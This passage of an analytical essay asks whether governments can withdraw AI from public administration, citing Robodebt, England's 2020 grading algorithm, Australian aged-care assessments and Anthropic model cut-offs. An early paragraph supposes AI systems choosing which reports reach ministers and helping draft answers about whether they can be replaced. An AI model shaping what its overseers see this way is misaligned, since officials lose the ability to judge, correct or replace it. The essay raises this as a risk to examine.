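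Such advice can seem correct because ministers follow it. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, ministers who believe investors will leave may drop a plan before any investor has thought about it, and their retreat then looks like proof that the plan was impossible.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) describes a danger that Mitterrand did not face. If AI systems select which reports reach ministers and draft their decisions, ministers may keep their formal powers but lose control of the judgements behind them. Fabius could ask the head of the Treasury about the state of the reserves, but a minister who asks whether officials could replace an AI system may receive an answer that the same system helped to write. This risk is plausible, though not a documented pattern, and it would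 make a claim that there is no alternative harder to check.

### Obstacles that France did not face

Mitterrand could change economic policy because his staff already knew how to carry out either policy. A government that removes AI may no longer have officials who know how to make the decisions the AI had been making. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* notes that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", in the same two years that the administration was cutting their staff. These figures show that AI use and staff cuts happened together, but they don't measure lost expertise, since not all of these systems make decisions or replace anyone.

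Expertise can disappear faster than a government can rebuild it. If a tenth of an office's experienced officials leave each year and nobody replaces them, 59 per cent remain after five years and 35 per cent after ten. Suppose the benefits office in the example has only 2,500 experienced officials left and needs 25,000. If training takes two years and each experienced official can train three others at a time, the office would have 10,000 after two years and up to 40,000 after four. It would reach its target only near the end of a normal parliamentary term, and opponents could spend most of that term pointing to backlogs and promising to bring AI back.

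Dependence on a few foreign suppliers is another difference. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the two newest models of the American AI company Anthropic. The company disabled both for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). It restored Fable 5 on 30 June, but offered the more powerful Mythos 5 only to US-based organisations that the federal government had approved (Associated Press, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm*, 2026). A ministry outside the US that used either model to process claims would have lost access without notice for more than two weeks because of a decision in Washington.

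Later that June, even parts of the National Security Agency, a US intelligence service, lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute over Anthropic's position as a supplier, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

These cut-offs resemble capital flight in their speed but work in the opposite direction, because they hurt governments that rely on AI and so give them a reason to keep enough officials to take over. But a supplier whose software runs many parts of a state has some power over a government that wants to remove it from only one. The supplier could raise its prices for the rest or decline to support a mixed system.

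Finally, a government may not be able to switch off one system at a time. After March 1983 France gave up the expansion but kept retirement at 60, because neither policy depended on the other for its daily operation. A benefits system, by contrast, may need the output of an identity system, a tax system and a fraud model. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI is becoming part of how states carry out their basic functions. It gives the example of Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose chief technology officer announced in 2021 that it aimed to be the "central operating system" of the US government. If one company came close to that aim, removing AI from a single office could require changes in many others.

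A simpler way to restore human decisions is to leave the AI system running and give officials the legal power to replace its results. Other systems would receive decisions in the same format as before, whether an official or the AI made them. The government would still depend on the supplier, and busy officials might approve whatever the system proposed. But the government could begin in one office, without waiting until it could replace everything.

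### Governments that withdrew automated systems

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-known automated systems that a government has withdrawn. From 2015 the government used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid benefits, and it often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so they would appear to have been earning while they claimed benefits. In such cases the government demanded repayment of money that people did not owe.

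The Australian government stopped relying on income averaging alone to raise Robodebt debts in November 2019, when a legal challenge reached the Federal Court, and promised in May 2020 to repay A$721 million. A Royal Commission began only in 2022, after a change of government. *The Chancellor Trap* therefore gives a misleading sequence when it argues that the system's presumption of correctness shifted the burden of proof to recipients and silenced their complaints until the scale of the injustice forced the commission. The slow response to complaints supports the essay's argument about filtered information, but a court case was enough to make the government change course.

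There is no sign that investors wanted Australia to keep the scheme. It appealed to the government because it seemed to save the budget money. The repayments came to less than 0.04 per cent of GDP, too little to alarm the government's lenders.

England dropped an automated system much faster in August 2020. Its exam regulator, Ofqual, had used an algorithm to set school-leaving grades after the government cancelled exams because of the pandemic, and the algorithm lowered almost 40 per cent of the grades that teachers had proposed. Students protested, and four days after publishing the results the government switched to the teachers' grades. It could act quickly because those grades already existed. A benefits office with no recent human decisions to use instead would need far longer.

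British governments in 2026 also dropped two plans for digital checks on the public, though neither was an AI decision system already in use. In July the incoming prime minister, Andy Burnham, abandoned a national digital identity scheme after nearly 3 million people signed a petition against it. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) gives a projected cost of £1.8 billion over three years, or about 0.02 per cent of GDP a year. That cost was a reason to drop the scheme. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026), a spokesperson said the money and time would go to needs such as the cost of living.

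In November, *Plans to allow DWP to snoop on benefit claimant bank accounts scrapped* (Lynch, 2026) reported that the finance minister had cancelled a plan to let officials see the savings of people claiming Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. The government was still pursuing other automation. Ten days later, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews, Raising Concerns Over Transparency* (IBTimes UK, 2026) described the Department for Work and Pensions' trial of an AI model that picks out claims for review, with staff making all the decisions.

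The current dispute over aged care in Australia is closer to AI administration as defined here, because the law gives human assessors no power to replace the algorithm's result. A petition on Change.org, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, claims that the department warned the minister about this restriction three days before the system began in November 2025. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had failed to follow two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, on explaining automated decisions and on creating a body to audit them. The Ombudsman did not test whether the results were clinically correct, so nobody yet knows how often the algorithm is wrong.

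The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let officials substitute their own decision for the algorithm's. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee called for immediate legislation in November. According to the petition, the Senate has already passed a bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house. The government has offered only a review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027, and an independent review of the algorithms, due to report in the first half of that year.

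The department defends the system as a consistent way to share out limited funds, and doesn't mention investors or foreign competition. It is probably less worried about paying for officials' time than about the cost of what they would decide. If officials changed a tenth of 200,000 results and each change added A$10,000 of care a year, spending would rise by A$200 million, more than three times the assumed cost of their work. An algorithm that nobody can overrule gives a finance ministry firm control over spending, which is a strong reason for a government to keep one, even in a country with no foreign investors. The committee argued that the system also creates costs, because flawed scoring delays care and puts older people in hospital.

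A government has also failed to drop an AI supplier it wanted to exclude. In August 2026 a US federal judge ruled that the Trump administration's attempts to punish and ban Anthropic were unlawful (FedScoop, *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, 2026). The obstacle was legal, and the ruling concerned one company rather than the use of AI.

Market pressure has no visible role in any of these cases. The causes were courts, protesters, parliaments and budgets. But the cases are a poor test of the competition argument, because the systems were narrow, cheap to replace or still at the planning stage. Robodebt was also unlawful, and the grading algorithm had obvious faults. No government has yet withdrawn a large AI system that worked well and saved a lot of money, the case in which competitive pressure should be greatest. Some governments may also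 have considered removing AI but never announced it for fear of losing investment, and a list of withdrawals would not include them.

### What would show the comparison to be right

The French comparison would gain strong support if a government announced the end of AI administration and, within days, its bond yields rose or its currency fell while those of similar countries stayed level. The announcement would have to include a way to pay for the officials who would replace the AI. Otherwise investors might be reacting to a larger deficit, as they did when Liz Truss's government announced tax cuts in Britain in 2022.

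The reaction would also have to be large enough to force a decision. Suppose the country in the cost example has debt equal to its GDP, €3,000 billion, and refinances a tenth of it each year. If yields rose by 0.05 percentage points, the extra interest would cost €0.15 billion in the first year, which a determined government could ignore. If they rose by one point, it would cost €3 billion in the first year, more than the benefits office, and €30 billion a year once all the debt was refinanced at the higher rate. The parallel with 1983 would be close if the government then gave up while its new officials were coping with the work.

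The slower version of the argument needs different evidence. Researchers would have to follow countries with similar taxes, wages and laws for perhaps ten years, and find that those that returned decisions to officials attracted less investment. They would also have to show that companies moved because administration had become slower or more expensive. A single country that lost investment during a recession would prove very little.

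If a large country restored human decisions in its tax or benefits offices, kept them for a full parliamentary term and paid no more to borrow than its neighbours, that would be strong evidence against the comparison, because it would show that markets lack the power the argument assumes. A successful override law in Australia would be much weaker evidence, because the cost is tiny and the Australian dollar floats.

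The hardest case to interpret would be a government that backed down before any price had moved. Its ministers would probably say that investors had left them no choice. Their papers might show that a lender or large employer had threatened to leave, or only that advisers had predicted that one would.
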